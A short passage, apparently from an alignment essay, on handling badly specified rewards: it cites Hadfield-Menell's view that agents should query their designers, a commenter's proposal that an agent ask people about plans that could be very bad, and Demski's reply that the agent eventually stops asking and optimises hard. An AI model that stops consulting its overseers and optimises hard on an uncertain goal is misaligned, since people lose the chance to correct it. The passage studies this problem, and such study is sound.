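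A rejected score is also a reason to collect more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for dealing with badly specified rewards. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggested that an agent should ask people about any plan that would be very bad under some plausible goal. Demski replied that further questions will eventually no longer be worth asking, and that the agent will then optimise hard for whatever mixture of goals remains.
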